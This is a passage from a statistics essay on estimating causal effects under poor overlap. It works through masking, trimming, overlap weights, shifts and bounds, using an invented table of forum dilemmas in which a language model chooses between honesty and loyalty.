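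The last row, which uses LEACE, has the best overlap but no benefit. LEACE removes everything in a representation that linearly predicts a chosen feature. A confounder predicts the treatment by definition, so LEACE removes the confounders too. In the invented table, erasing the difference in harm between loyalty and convenience posts and then adjusting with a linear regression would give the raw gap of 13 points, not the 20-point gap among posts with harm.

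Feldman and colleagues' remedy carries a similar risk. They subtract from each number in the embedding the part that the treatment predicts. This greatly reduced bias in their simulations, but the simulations had two advantages that forum posts lack. They generated the high and low versions from the same starting texts, so the two sides were alike in most respects. They also simulated the outcomes from the embeddings that remained after the subtraction, so the subtraction could not remove a confounder.

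An analyst has to keep enough of the text to control confounding, but not so much that overlap disappears. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, call this a trade-off between fidelity and overlap. They suggest comparing representations of the text by a "robustness value", the estimated effect divided by σν, where σ² is the average squared error of the outcome predictions and ν² is the average squared weight. A larger value means the omitted language would have to matter more before the estimated effect could have the wrong sign.

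### Overlap by force

Neubrander and colleagues also tested masking on about 13,500 real Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome with weak confounding, masking reduced the bias from 0.151 to 0.029, and 96% of the scores were between 0.1 and 0.9. With Gui and Veitch's method, only 2.2% were in that range, and the bias was between 0.05 and 0.19, depending on how the researchers handled the extreme scores. Masking had the lowest mean squared error in three of the four settings and was a close second in the other.

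However, the 96% is partly due to a penalty. Training penalizes the network for every score outside 0.1 to 0.9 and adjusts the size of the penalty until about 90% of scores are inside. When the researchers masked the words but dropped the penalty, only 16% to 27% of scores were in the range. Yet the mean squared error was lower without the penalty in three of the four settings, though only barely in one of them. A high share of scores in the range is therefore poor evidence of a good estimate.

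For forum dilemmas, the penalty could also hide a real gap. Harmless posts in the invented table have an average score of 0.005, so at most 5% of them can have a true score of 0.1 or more. Even if every post with harm scores between 0.1 and 0.9, a representation that records harm can correctly place at most about 62% of all posts in that range. A network that reached the 90% target would have to misstate the scores or stop recording harm.

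### Keeping only the words that matter

Separation can also arise when the treatment isn't in the text. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, study doctors' notes about intensive care patients with sepsis, where the treatment is intravenous fluid. Most words in a note are irrelevant or redundant, but with enough of them a flexible model can find combinations that happen to separate treated from untreated patients. The estimated propensity scores are then extreme even though the true scores, given the relevant words, are not. The names of towns, jobs and pets could have the same effect in forum posts.

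Zhang and Cai train a network to give each word a weight between 0 and 1 and to predict the treatment and the outcome from the weighted words. They penalize the network for keeping many words and for dependence between its errors in predicting the treatment and its errors in predicting the outcome. They measure this dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion. If the network discards a word that affects both the treatment and the outcome, the two sets of errors will tend to be related.

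Zhang and Cai present this as a one-way check, in which dependence shows that something is missing but independence doesn't prove that nothing is. For a yes-or-no treatment, it is doubtful that dependence shows even that. Their proof assumes that the treatment equals a function of the relevant words plus noise that is independent of the text. When the treatment is coded as 0 or 1, the noise must be either −g or 1 − g, where g is the propensity score, so its distribution changes whenever g does. This violates the assumption, so the check is better treated as a useful rule of thumb.

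They tested the method on real notes with simulated treatments and outcomes that depended on words related to infection:

| Method | Scores outside 0.03 to 0.97 | Average error of the weighting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DragonNet (all words) | 28.9% | 1.19 |
| CausalBERT (all words) | 31.0% | 1.39 |
| Word selection | 10.7% | 0.70 |
| Word selection without the dependence penalty | 17.4% | 0.98 |

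The dependence penalty did not improve estimates made from the outcome predictions alone. Their average error was 0.19 with the full method and 0.15 without the penalty, so whether the penalty helps depends on the estimator.

Word selection would not solve the main problem with dilemmas. The words that express loyalty predict the contrast, and if loyalty influences the model's choice, they also predict that choice, so the network would tend to keep them. An analyst would have to mask those words first and then select from the rest.

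### Loyalty has no word list

Neubrander and colleagues had clear lists of positive and negative words, and in the Amazon test they kept only reviews whose sentiment words all came from one list. A post about loyalty may not use the word or any synonym, so a word list like the moral dictionary would probably miss many posts about loyalty.

A language model could mark the phrases that express loyalty in each post, and the guarantee for deletion would still apply if the remaining text satisfied the condition. But a phrase that expresses loyalty often describes a confounder too. Deleting the sentence "She made me swear not to tell Dan, and he'd be crushed if he knew" removes the promise, which expresses loyalty, and also the harm to Dan, which is a confounder. To keep harm in the adjustment, the analyst can record it before masking and add it as a separate covariate, which the network of Neubrander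 and colleagues allows.

Closeness is harder to adjust for, because a phrase like "my best friend of twenty years" describes how close two people are and also why one owes the other loyalty. Deleting the phrase removes closeness from the adjustment, but keeping it leaves the contrast easy to predict. No masking rule can settle this, because the answer depends on the estimand. The analyst must decide whether a long friendship is part of the loyalty under study or a circumstance to hold constant.

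The condition that readers perceive the intended treatment is also doubtful here, because the reader is the model under study, and it may not detect an obligation in a post that the labeller classified as loyalty.

An analyst without a word list could use the penalty alone. In the Amazon test, this put 76% to 91% of scores in range and had a lower mean squared error than the raw comparison in every setting, though its error was usually higher than that of masking and the penalty combined. For forum posts, however, the penalty pushes scores towards the middle whether the gap is apparent or real.

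Even perfect masking can only restore overlap that the representation destroyed, not supply posts that nobody wrote. The guarantee keeps the scores within the limits set by the true confounders, and in the invented table the lower limit is 0.5%. Without the 20 harmless loyalty posts, that limit would be zero. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) instead uses a language model to rewrite the texts, which works even when one side of the comparison is missing. However, this creates new data, and the rewriting may change more than the analyst intended.

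### Telling the two kinds of gap apart

An analyst can distinguish the two by measuring overlap twice on the same posts, first with a few hand-coded covariates and then with the embedding. The covariates should be the ones chosen for the joint counts, and they should be coded separately from the value contrast. The embedding scores should be for posts that the classifier wasn't trained on.

| Hand-coded covariates | Whole-text embedding | Likely explanation |
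|---|---|---|
| Good overlap | Good overlap | No sign of a gap |
| Good overlap | Poor overlap | The embedding encodes the contrast, or the coders missed a covariate |
| Poor overlap | Poor overlap | A real gap, possibly with an apparent one on top |
| Poor overlap | Good overlap | The embedding or the fitted model has lost a covariate |

In the invented table, 59.8% of posts have scores between 0.1 and 0.9 when the analyst uses harm alone. When the analyst adds the text, at most 20% do if the embedding classifier is wrong only 2% of the time. The 40.2% of posts in which nobody gets hurt are therefore in a real thin region, and at least another 39.8% fall out of range only when the analyst adds the text.

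Zhang and Cai report figures of this kind for real treatments. With 42 covariates from the patients' records, 8.2% of scores were outside 0.03 to 0.97. Adding the notes raised this to 20.4%, and selecting words from the notes reduced it to zero. We would expect an apparent gap to produce the rise, but the zero is suspicious. Scores based on more information must average out to the scores based on less. So if a group of patients truly had less than a 3% chance of treatment given their records, some of them must still have less than a 3% chance once the notes are added. Either the first model's scores made the gap look larger than it was, or the last model's scores hid a real gap.

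If the hand-coded covariates overlap well and the embedding doesn't, the analyst should mask the phrases that express loyalty and retrain the classifier. If it can still tell the two kinds of post apart, someone should read the posts it classifies most confidently and look for a circumstance that the coders didn't record. Perhaps the deceived person has asked the writer a direct question in most loyalty posts but in few convenience posts. A direct question could easily make a model more likely to answer honestly, so the coders would need to add it as a covariate and recount the cells.

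## Changing the question to one the data can answer

An analyst who finds only a handful of genuine posts in a thin region, and can't collect more, can still change the estimand so that the answer hardly depends on them. Ring and Schomaker describe two ways to do this. The analyst can average over a different population of posts, or ask about a different change to the posts. Ring and Schomaker see both as a trade between staying close to the original question and asking something the data can answer. (The analyst could also leave the awkward covariate out of the adjustment, but that brings the confounding back.)

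### Trimming

Trimming means dropping posts that have few or no counterparts on the other side of the contrast. Analysts used to choose the cut-off informally. Crump, Hotz and colleagues derived a rule for it in *Moving the Goalposts* (2006) and later published it in *Biometrika* as *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009).

Dropping posts makes the sample smaller, which reduces precision, but it also removes the posts where the effect is hardest to estimate. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere, a post with propensity score e adds to the variance in proportion to 1/(e(1 − e)). The best cut-off α then satisfies

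$$\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} = 2\,E\left[\frac{1}{e(1-e)} \;\Big|\; \frac{1}{e(1-e)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right]$$

so a post stays if its contribution is at most twice the average among the posts that stay. The procedure is:

1. Estimate each post's propensity score from the covariates.
2. Solve for α, and drop every post with a score below α or above 1 − α.
3. Estimate the scores again on the remaining posts, as *Nonparametric tests for treatment effect heterogeneity in observational studies* (2021) does, and adjust as usual.
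4. Describe the dropped posts in words.

In the invented table, each harmless post contributes about 202 and each post with harm about 4.5. The rule gives α ≈ 0.13 and drops all 4,020 harmless posts. The analyst loses 40% of the collection, yet the variance falls by a factor of about 11. The estimate is that loyalty lowers the rate of honest choices by 20 points, plus or minus 2, when silence would hurt a third party. (If loyalty lowered the rate by 40 points in harmless posts, the average over all posts would be 28, so the trimmed figure would be a biased answer to the original question.)

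Many analysts skip the calculation and keep only cases with scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Crump and colleagues tried a range of score distributions, and this shortcut never gave a variance more than 4% above the optimum.

The rule can discard most of a dataset. In a well-known study of job training, it dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people. Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas (2020), in *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification*, estimated the effect of smoking during pregnancy on birth weight among 157,988 first-time mothers, and the 0.1 cut-off removed 82.6% of them. The estimated effect was −118 grams without trimming, −138 with a cut-off of 0.05 and −154 with 0.1. Each cut-off defines a different group of mothers, so all three estimates could be correct answers to different questions. D'Amour and colleagues expect heavy losses when there are many covariates, because small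 imbalances add up until few cases have moderate scores.

Step 4 is easy in the invented table but can be harder with twenty covariates, because the dropped posts might be a mixture of harmless secrets, disputes at work and quarrels between estranged siblings. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) warns that findings are hard to act on when nobody can describe the people they apply to, and repeats the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's advice to redefine the population in terms of the covariates. An analyst could describe the dropped posts with a small decision tree, as in the search for thin regions, and then use that description instead to decide which posts to drop.

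Recording why posts were dropped also helps. *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates* (2026) sorts excluded patients by cause, because only some of them could be included with better recruitment. For forum posts, it is useful to distinguish gaps that arose by chance from structural ones.

If the study compares several values that conflict with honesty, such as loyalty, convenience and privacy, a post should stay in the sample only if each of those values is reasonably likely given the post's covariates. *Propensity Score Matching and Subclassification in Observational Studies with Multi-level Treatments* (2015) extends the rule of Crump and colleagues to this case. With five or six values, very few posts may qualify.

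### Overlap weights

Trimming treats a post with a score of 0.101 as fully relevant and one with 0.099 as irrelevant. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, avoid the sharp boundary by giving each case a weight equal to its probability of being on the opposite side. A loyalty post gets 1 − e and a convenience post gets e. If τ(x) is the effect of loyalty at covariates x, the estimand becomes

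$$\frac{E[\,e(X)(1-e(X))\,\tau(X)\,]}{E[\,e(X)(1-e(X))\,]}$$

The factor e(1 − e) is largest at a score of one half and shrinks to zero as the score approaches 0 or 1. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere, no other weighting of this kind gives a more precise estimate in large samples. If the scores come from a logistic regression, the two sides have exactly the same weighted average on every covariate in the regression.

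For the loyalty posts in the invented table, the two kinds of weight are:

| Loyalty posts | Number | Inverse-probability weight | Share of total | Overlap weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets hurt | 20 | 201 | 40.2% | 0.995 | 1.5% |
| A third party gets hurt | 3,980 | 1.5 | 59.8% | 0.334 | 98.5% |

The overlap-weighted estimate is about −20 points, and it would stay between −20.9 and −19.4 even if the missing rate were 0% or 100%. The method keeps every post but, like trimming, essentially measures the effect of loyalty when somebody gets hurt. A study that uses these weights should therefore report how common each circumstance is before and after weighting. Here, posts involving harm make up 59.8% of the sample but carry 98.5% of the weight.

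Li and colleagues also point out that a linear regression with a separate intercept for each covariate combination gives the same weights. So the additive model's loyalty coefficient of −0.20 was already an overlap-weighted effect.

Li and colleagues compared the medical spending of white and Asian Americans. Inverse-probability weighting gave almost a third of the Asian group's weight to one woman out of 1,446, because her body mass index of 55.4 was very unusual in that group. The estimated spending gap was $2,253, with a standard error of $735. Overlap weights gave a gap of $1,274, with a standard error of $226, and nobody had more than 0.09% of the weight. The overlap-weighted estimate is far more stable, but it describes people whose characteristics are common in both groups.

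In medicine, evidence about such a population is useful because patients with scores near one half are often those whose doctors disagree about the treatment. It's hard to see an equivalent for forum posts. There, a score near one half means only that, given the circumstances, loyalty and convenience were about equally likely to oppose honesty, and nobody has to decide which of them will.

### Estimating the bundle

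An analyst can also stop trying to separate the values. In the invented table, 3,980 posts have both loyalty and harm and 4,000 have neither, so there is ample data to compare the two groups. The model picks honesty in 70% of posts with both values and 80% of posts with neither, a difference of 10 percentage points.

The analyst can estimate the joint effect of loyalty and harm and give up any claim about either of them alone. Losing the separate effects matters a lot here because they work in opposite directions. When honesty conflicts with convenience, harm raises the rate of honest choices by 10 points, and loyalty then lowers it by 20. If the two effects had been equal in size, the joint effect would have been zero, and a careless reader might have concluded that the model was indifferent to loyalty. A joint estimate is easier to interpret when both values favour the same option, or when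 people care about the bundle as a whole. For example, a company that wants to know how its chatbot handles the typical loyalty dilemma on a forum may not need to separate loyalty from harm.

Pollution researchers often do something similar. Rudolph and colleagues describe methods that combine several chemicals into a summary index and treat it as a single exposure. The index can show that a mixture is harmful without identifying the harmful chemical.

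Merging values into broader ones, as in *Growth First, Care Second?*, is another version of this remedy. A merged value's score depends on how many of its dilemmas come from each narrower value. Suppose a model picks honesty over loyalty 70% of the time and over gratitude 90% of the time, and loyalty and gratitude are merged into "obligations to others". In a forum with equal numbers of loyalty and gratitude posts, the model picks honesty 80% of the time. In a forum with four loyalty posts for every gratitude post, the same model picks it 74% of the time. A study that merges values should therefore report the share of dilemmas that comes from each narrower value.

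### Shifts that the data support

These approaches all change which posts or features are compared. The alternative is to keep every post and ask about a smaller change than making loyalty conflict with honesty in all of them.

Bao and Schomaker, in *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, worked out a method for treatments that vary in amount. Their example is the concentration of an HIV drug, efavirenz, in children's blood. Children who break the drug down quickly rarely reach high concentrations, so it is unrealistic to ask what would happen if every child had one. For dilemmas in which a labeller has scored loyalty from 0 to 10, the method would go as follows:

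1. Model how loyalty scores are distributed among posts with the same covariates.
2. For each post, find its supported range, which consists of the most likely scores that together have a probability of, say, 95%.
3. For a target score a, calculate the non-overlap ratio, the share of posts whose supported range does not include a.
4. Assign the target to every post that supports it, and the nearest supported score to every other post.
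5. Predict the model's choice at each assigned score with a regression, and average the predictions.

Suppose the data support loyalty scores from 0 to 3 in harmless posts and from 0 to 9 in posts with harm. For a target of 8 in the invented collection, the non-overlap ratio is 40.2%. The method would set loyalty to 8 in the posts with harm and to 3 in the harmless ones, so the result describes setting loyalty as close to 8 as the forum's dilemmas allow.

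For nearly all of the 83 children, the data supported concentrations between about 1 and 3.5 milligrams per litre. The feasible curve was close to the standard one in that range, but the two diverged outside it, where the non-overlap ratio rose.

The same rule also works for the original yes-or-no contrast. Loyalty is outside the 95% range for harmless posts, so the rule assigns convenience to all of them, whatever the target. The effect is then zero in 40.2% of posts and −20 points in the rest, or −12 on average. The zeros result from what people post rather than from the model, so a forum with fewer harmless posts would give a larger effect for the same model. The supported range may also be based on very little data. If only three posts share a set of covariates, the range comes from those three posts or from a model's uncertain estimate.

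Ring and Schomaker mention an even less demanding question, about the effect of an incremental propensity score intervention, which needs no overlap. This intervention usually multiplies the odds of the treatment by the same factor for everyone. Doubling the odds of loyalty in the invented table would raise its share from 0.5% to 1% of harmless posts and from 67% to 80% of posts with harm. Honest choices would fall by between 1.6 and 1.8 points overall, whatever the missing rate is. The data support this answer well, but Ring and Schomaker object that such estimands can be hard to interpret and further from the original question. Probably no one wants to know what would happen if loyalty dilemmas became somewhat more common.

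Rudolph and colleagues apply shifts to mixtures, which resemble bundles of values more closely. They might ask what would happen if exposure to every pesticide were 20% lower, and the answer can be interpreted much like a regression coefficient for the whole mixture. If the data don't support the shift, the analyst tries a smaller or different one. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that the usual standard errors don't account for this search.

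The data often support shifting two components together better than shifting one alone. When Rudolph and colleagues halved one class of insecticide and left a class of fungicides unchanged, many of the resulting combinations were outside the observed data, although the new insecticide levels were unremarkable by themselves. Halving loyalty while keeping severe harm could cause the same problem. Reducing both scores moves a post towards the many posts that have little of either, but the result is again about the bundle as a whole. To find out whether loyalty and harm interact, the analyst would need to compare the joint shift with a shift in each alone, and those separate shifts depend on combinations with little data.

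### How the methods perform in simulations

Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 2,000 cases each, with an effect that varied with the propensity score. These are their results under poor overlap. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value, so it should be about 95%.

| Method | True value of its own target | Bias, correct score model | Coverage | Bias, score model lacks a squared term | Coverage |
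|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | 1.17 | 9.2% | 74% | −32.1% | 92% |
| Trimming at 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.6% | 94% | −12.5% | 46% |
| Overlap weights | 1.38 | 0.3% | 95% | −11.0% | 33% |

Zhou and colleagues evaluate each method against its own target, and the targets differ. By that measure, trimming and overlap weights do far better when the score model is correct. But someone who used overlap weights and reported the result as the average for everyone would overstate that average by about 18%, and the narrow interval could make them too confident in it.

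The last two columns show that changing the estimand doesn't protect against a bad score model. In those columns, inverse-probability weighting has much better coverage than overlap weights despite its larger bias, because its standard errors are about seven times as large.

Trimming can also make an estimate less precise. Li and colleagues calculated that when one group was 20 times as large as the other, trimming at 0.1 raised the variance from 2.48 to 3.31, on a scale where a simple difference in averages has a variance of 1. Overlap weights gave 1.06. Forum data could easily be this lopsided if the study concerns a rare value.

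Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, tested the effect of trimming extreme cases while keeping the original target. A doubly robust estimator combines a propensity model with an outcome model and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is right. In simulations where the propensity model was right and the outcome model wrong, coverage was 94% without trimming, 71% with a cut-off of 0.05 and 34% with 0.10. Only the outcome model can fill in for the trimmed cases, so a correct propensity model can no longer make up for a wrong outcome model. When the outcome model was right and the propensity model wrong, trimming raised coverage from 76% to about 95%.

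Ma and colleagues restore the coverage to between 94% and 95% with a correction that uses a smooth curve near the extreme scores to estimate what the trimmed cases contribute. This correction wouldn't help with the invented table, which has only two propensity scores and therefore no such curve.

Bao and Schomaker compared their method with trimming and with a plain outcome model, using 1,000 cases per dataset. The plain model did well when the true relationship was a straight line. When the relationship was curved, its errors grew at poorly supported levels and were larger than those of the feasible curve. The trimmed curve was erratic at the extremes, and where the non-overlap ratio approached 1, nobody was left to average over. In these simulations too, each method estimated a different quantity.

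Results on real data are more mixed. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), a retrospective on the job-training data, concludes that when overlap is poor, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared its estimates with a randomised experiment. Without trimming, adjustment removed most of the error in the raw comparison, but the estimates were still somewhat too high. But trimming made little difference in data on heart catheters, where *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (2025) estimates that the procedure raised the 30-day death rate by 5.8 percentage points in the trimmed population and 6.1 points in the full one.

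### An easier question under the old name

Critics of these methods think they let analysts replace a hard question with an easier one. Ma and colleagues mock the habit with a line adapted from a show tune: "When I'm not near the parameter I love, I love the parameter I'm near." Crump and colleagues, who titled their paper *Moving the Goalposts*, partly concede the point, saying they have no intrinsic interest in the population their rule selects.

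The objection is serious for research on values because trimming may remove the most informative posts. It removes those about secrets that hurt nobody, which are about the cleanest tests of honesty against loyalty in everyday life. The result applies to these posts only if loyalty has the same effect with and without harm, which the data can't show.

Crump and colleagues defend their approach by noting that randomised experiments also tend to use unrepresentative participants, and that researchers accept this to get a reliable comparison. They add that a precise estimate for part of the population can be reported alongside an imprecise one for the whole, and that the precise estimate is enough by itself if the question is whether a treatment affects anyone at all. This last argument applies well here. If, in posts where somebody gets hurt, the model picks honesty 20 percentage points less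 often when it is set against loyalty, then loyalty influences its choices in at least some circumstances, whatever happens in posts where nobody is hurt.

A narrow true claim is more useful than a broad one that rests on 20 posts, so the defence succeeds as long as the claim stays narrow in the abstract and the headline too. For the invented table, an analyst could write:

| Remedy | A finding the data support |
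|---|---|
| Trimming | "When silence would hurt a third party, the model picks honesty 20 points less often against loyalty than against convenience. We excluded the 40% of posts in which nobody would be hurt." |
| Overlap weights | "The model picks honesty about 20 points less often against loyalty than against convenience, in an average that gives 98.5% of the weight to posts in which somebody gets hurt." |
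| Bundle | "The model picks honesty 10 points less often in posts with both loyalty and harm than in posts with neither. We can't tell how much of this is due to loyalty." |
| Feasible shift | "If loyalty opposed honesty wherever this forum supports it, and convenience did elsewhere, the model would pick honesty 12 points less often than if convenience always did." |

None of these results would justify writing that "the model gives loyalty more weight than convenience" without a qualification.

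The new questions also allow fair comparisons between language models tested on the same collection of posts, but comparisons between forums are harder to interpret. Propensity scores depend on the posts and not on the models' choices, so every model gets the same trimmed set and the same weights. Two forums will usually end up with different populations. If the posts that remain after trimming are mostly about affairs in one forum and unpaid debts in the other, a difference between the results may have little to do with how the model weighs loyalty.

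## Keeping the question: bounds, limits on interactions and borrowed evidence

Some readers will still want the average effect of loyalty over all the posts, including the 40.2% in which nobody gets hurt. Analysts can keep that estimand only by filling the gap in the data with something other than forum posts. The regression models filled it through their choice of scale, which few readers would notice. A method that shows what has been added is better because readers can then dispute the addition.

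### Bounds on the average effect

Let m be the missing rate, the percentage of harmless loyalty dilemmas in which the model would pick honesty. Loyalty then changes the honest rate by m − 80 points when nobody gets hurt and by 70 − 90 = −20 points when somebody does. Weighting these two effects by their shares of the posts gives the average effect:

$$0.402\,(m - 80) + 0.598\,(-20) = 0.402\,m - 44.1$$

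The missing rate, m, must lie between 0% and 100%. Setting m to 0% gives −44.1 points, and setting it to 100% gives 40.2 − 44.1 = −3.9 points. These are bounds, the lowest and highest answers compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind in 1990.

The bounds are 40.2 points apart because 40.2% of the posts are in the thin region. Sampling error in the three full cells adds about a point at each end.

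A range of 40 points is wide, but all of it is below zero. Even if the model picked honesty in every harmless loyalty dilemma, loyalty would still lower the honest rate on average. The analyst can report this without assuming anything about the missing cell, as long as harm is the only confounder. When nobody gets hurt, though, the effect of loyalty could still be anything from −80 to +20 points.

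We can narrow the range by assuming that harm never lowers the honest rate, which is true of the convenience posts. If it is also true of the loyalty posts, m can't exceed 70%, the honest rate in the harmful loyalty posts, so the upper bound becomes 0.402 × 70 − 44.1 = −16.0. But this is a strong assumption, because it rules out a model that treats harmless secrets as too trivial for loyalty to matter and picks honesty in 80% of them, which seemed plausible earlier.

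Another option is to assume a limit on the interaction. If the effects of loyalty with and without harm differ by at most 10 points, the effect without harm is between −30 and −10, so m is between 50 and 70. The average effect is then between 0.402 × 50 − 44.1 = −24.0 and 0.402 × 70 − 44.1 = −16.0.

| Assumption about the missing cell | Missing rate | Effect when nobody gets hurt | Average effect over all posts |
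|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −80 to +20 | −44.1 to −3.9 |
| Harm never lowers the honest rate | 0% to 70% | −80 to −10 | −44.1 to −16.0 |
| Loyalty's effects with and without harm differ by at most 10 points | 50% to 70% | −30 to −10 | −24.0 to −16.0 |

The analyst needs to justify the limit of 10 points. One way is to take other values that conflict with honesty, such as privacy or gratitude, and measure how much their effects change when harm is present, using cells that contain data. Readers who find 10 points too strict can substitute their own limit d, which gives a range of −20 ± 0.402d. With d = 20, the range is −28.0 to −12.0.

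The same formula shows how wrong the additive model would have to be to change the conclusion. For the average effect to halve from −20 to −10, d would have to be about 25, meaning that loyalty would raise the honest rate by 5 points in harmless posts. An analyst who considers that very unlikely has good reason to believe the average effect is at least 10 points in size.

### Assuming that the rate changes gradually

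With covariates on a continuous scale, an analyst can assume that similar dilemmas lead to similar choices. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use this idea to predict how a new rule for choosing actions would perform, such as a rule for which article a website shows to which visitor, from records of an old rule that never took some of those actions. They assume that the average outcome of an action changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two cases. This is called a Lipschitz condition. If μ̂(xⱼ) is the fitted outcome for a supported case j, the outcome at an unsupported case x must satisfy

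$$\max_j\,[\hat\mu(x_j) - L\,d(x, x_j)] \;\le\; \mu(x) \;\le\; \min_j\,[\hat\mu(x_j) + L\,d(x, x_j)]$$

Each supported case gives a range for x, and the bounds are the overlap of all these ranges. We can ignore unsupported cases, because a path through one is never shorter than the direct path.

Khan and colleagues recommend deciding what the result has to show and then finding the largest L at which the bounds still show it, rather than committing to one value of L. In their example, a new rule was sure to achieve a click rate of 4.5% if L was at most 0.5. The steepest slope in the fitted model sets a minimum for L, but the outcome could change faster where there are no data.

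They tested the method on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page. Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, so the researchers could estimate the true click rates. They then discarded visits to imitate a more selective rule, leaving 10,086. The new rules they evaluated lacked support in between 4.3% and 16.8% of cases. The fitted model alone predicted too many clicks. With L = 1, the bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than bounds based only on the fact that a visitor either clicks or doesn't. At larger values of L, the method's bounds consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data.

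In a second test, on a yeast dataset, the data ruled out small values of L. With 10,000 observations, the fitted model was always too steep for L = 1 and usually too steep for L = 2. For L = 3 to L = 5, the bounds contained the true value, within a small tolerance, in 97% or 98% of trials. But L = 5 is a weak assumption, because it lets an outcome go from impossible to certain when a single covariate changes by a fifth of its range.

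These bounds treat the fitted model as accurate wherever there are data, and they come without a standard confidence interval. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, allow for noise as well. They start from a trimmed estimate and ask how much the dropped cases could change the full average:

1. Split the cases into those with and without enough overlap.
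2. Calculate an ordinary confidence interval for the contribution of the cases with overlap.
3. For the other cases, calculate an interval that holds for every outcome function whose slope is at most L.
4. Add the two intervals, each at the 97.5% level, to get a 95% interval for the full average.

They increase L until the conclusion changes, then judge whether the outcome could really change that fast. To set a benchmark, they take each case with overlap, compute the slope of the fitted model between it and every other such case, and record a high percentile of those slopes, such as the 95th. The benchmark is the largest of these percentiles.

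The researchers tried this on 539 people from a randomised experiment in Pennsylvania in 1988–89, which offered unemployed people bonuses for finding work. Because the experiment was randomised, they knew the average effect. They then simulated observational datasets in which people with unusually large or small estimated effects were nearly all on one side of the comparison. As overlap worsened, intervals from the trimmed data missed the true average more often. The combined intervals had valid coverage throughout when L was set at the 95th percentile. The intervals for the dropped cases contained the true value in every run, so they were wider than 95% intervals need to be.

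The position of a gap also matters. In a simulation by Ma, Huang and Namkoong, the worst-case interval was three to four and a half times as long when the gap was split between the two ends of the covariate's range as when a gap of the same total width was in the middle. A gap in the middle has data on both sides, but "nobody gets hurt" is the end of any scale of harm, so an analyst can have data on only one side of it.

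Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, extend the approach to shifts in continuous treatments, such as a 20% cut in everyone's exposure to a pesticide. They keep the shift unchanged even when it leads outside the supported region. In those cases, they take the predicted outcome at the nearest supported point and add and subtract L times the distance to that point. (Their confidence intervals use a point slightly inside the region instead of on its edge.) They compute the same kind of benchmark for L from the 99th percentile and report results for several values around it.

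In their simulations, the intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time in every reported setting, while a standard method that ignores the gap had coverage as low as 60%. The intervals' coverage depends on L. It was still 97% when L was set to half its correct value, but at a quarter of that value it fell to 93% overall and below 95% in four of six designs.

They also reanalysed the pesticide data of Rudolph and colleagues, with 259 participants and high blood pressure as the outcome. When they reduced all seven classes of pesticide together by up to 20%, at least 97% of the combinations stayed within the supported region. When they reduced only neonicotinoids, a quarter of the combinations fell outside it after a 5% cut and nearly half after a 20% cut. The standard method's estimates showed a benefit from every cut in neonicotinoids. With L at its benchmark, the new intervals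 excluded zero only for cuts below 5%, where the effect was negligible. The apparent benefit of larger cuts therefore depended on extrapolation.

### Distance between yes-or-no labels

In the invented table, the only distance from the missing cell to another loyalty cell is the step from "nobody gets hurt" to "somebody gets hurt". If we call that distance 1, the Lipschitz condition becomes

$$70 - L \le m \le 70 + L$$

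L is then the largest effect that harm could have on loyalty posts. The analyst can't use the supported loyalty posts to choose L, because they all involve harm. Harm raises the honest rate of convenience posts by 10 points, which suggests that L should be at least 10. With L = 10, m is between 60 and 80, and the average effect is between −20.0 and −12.0.

That range is quite different from −24.0 to −16.0, although both use a limit of 10 points. Limiting the interaction centres the range on the additive model's prediction of 60%, while limiting the slope centres it on the neighbouring cell's 70%, much as a decision tree would copy a neighbouring cell's value. An analyst therefore has to say which quantity is limited to 10 points.

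Additional labels make distance harder to define. Suppose one post differs from its nearest supported neighbour only in whether the people are friends or colleagues, and another differs only in whether the deceived person asked a direct question. Both distances are 1 if we count the labels that differ (the Hamming distance), but a direct question might change the model's choice much more. Khan and colleagues warn that with categories, the condition may hold only for large values of L. Koo and colleagues never compare cases across categories, so each category must have its own supported cases. An embedding would give a distance between any two posts, but it has so many dimensions that most posts would be far apart and the bounds would be loose.

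Scores are more promising. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the data support loyalty scores up to 3 in harmless posts, and the analyst wants to know what would happen at 8. Bao and Schomaker's method would use a score of 3 in those posts, which changes the question. The method of Koo and colleagues would keep the original question and report the rate at 3, plus or minus 5L. If L is 4 percentage points per point of loyalty, the bounds are ±20 points in 40.2% of the posts, or ±8 points on average across all posts, which is fairly wide.

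### Setting high-order interactions to zero

Statisticians who design experiments with several factors often assume that interactions among many factors are negligible. Yu and Ding (2024), in *Balancing Weights for Causal Inference in Observational Factorial Studies*, use this assumption to handle missing combinations. Their method weights the observed cases to imitate an experiment in which every combination of factors is equally common. They show that the weights must balance the other factors as well as the covariates, because those factors also affect the outcome.

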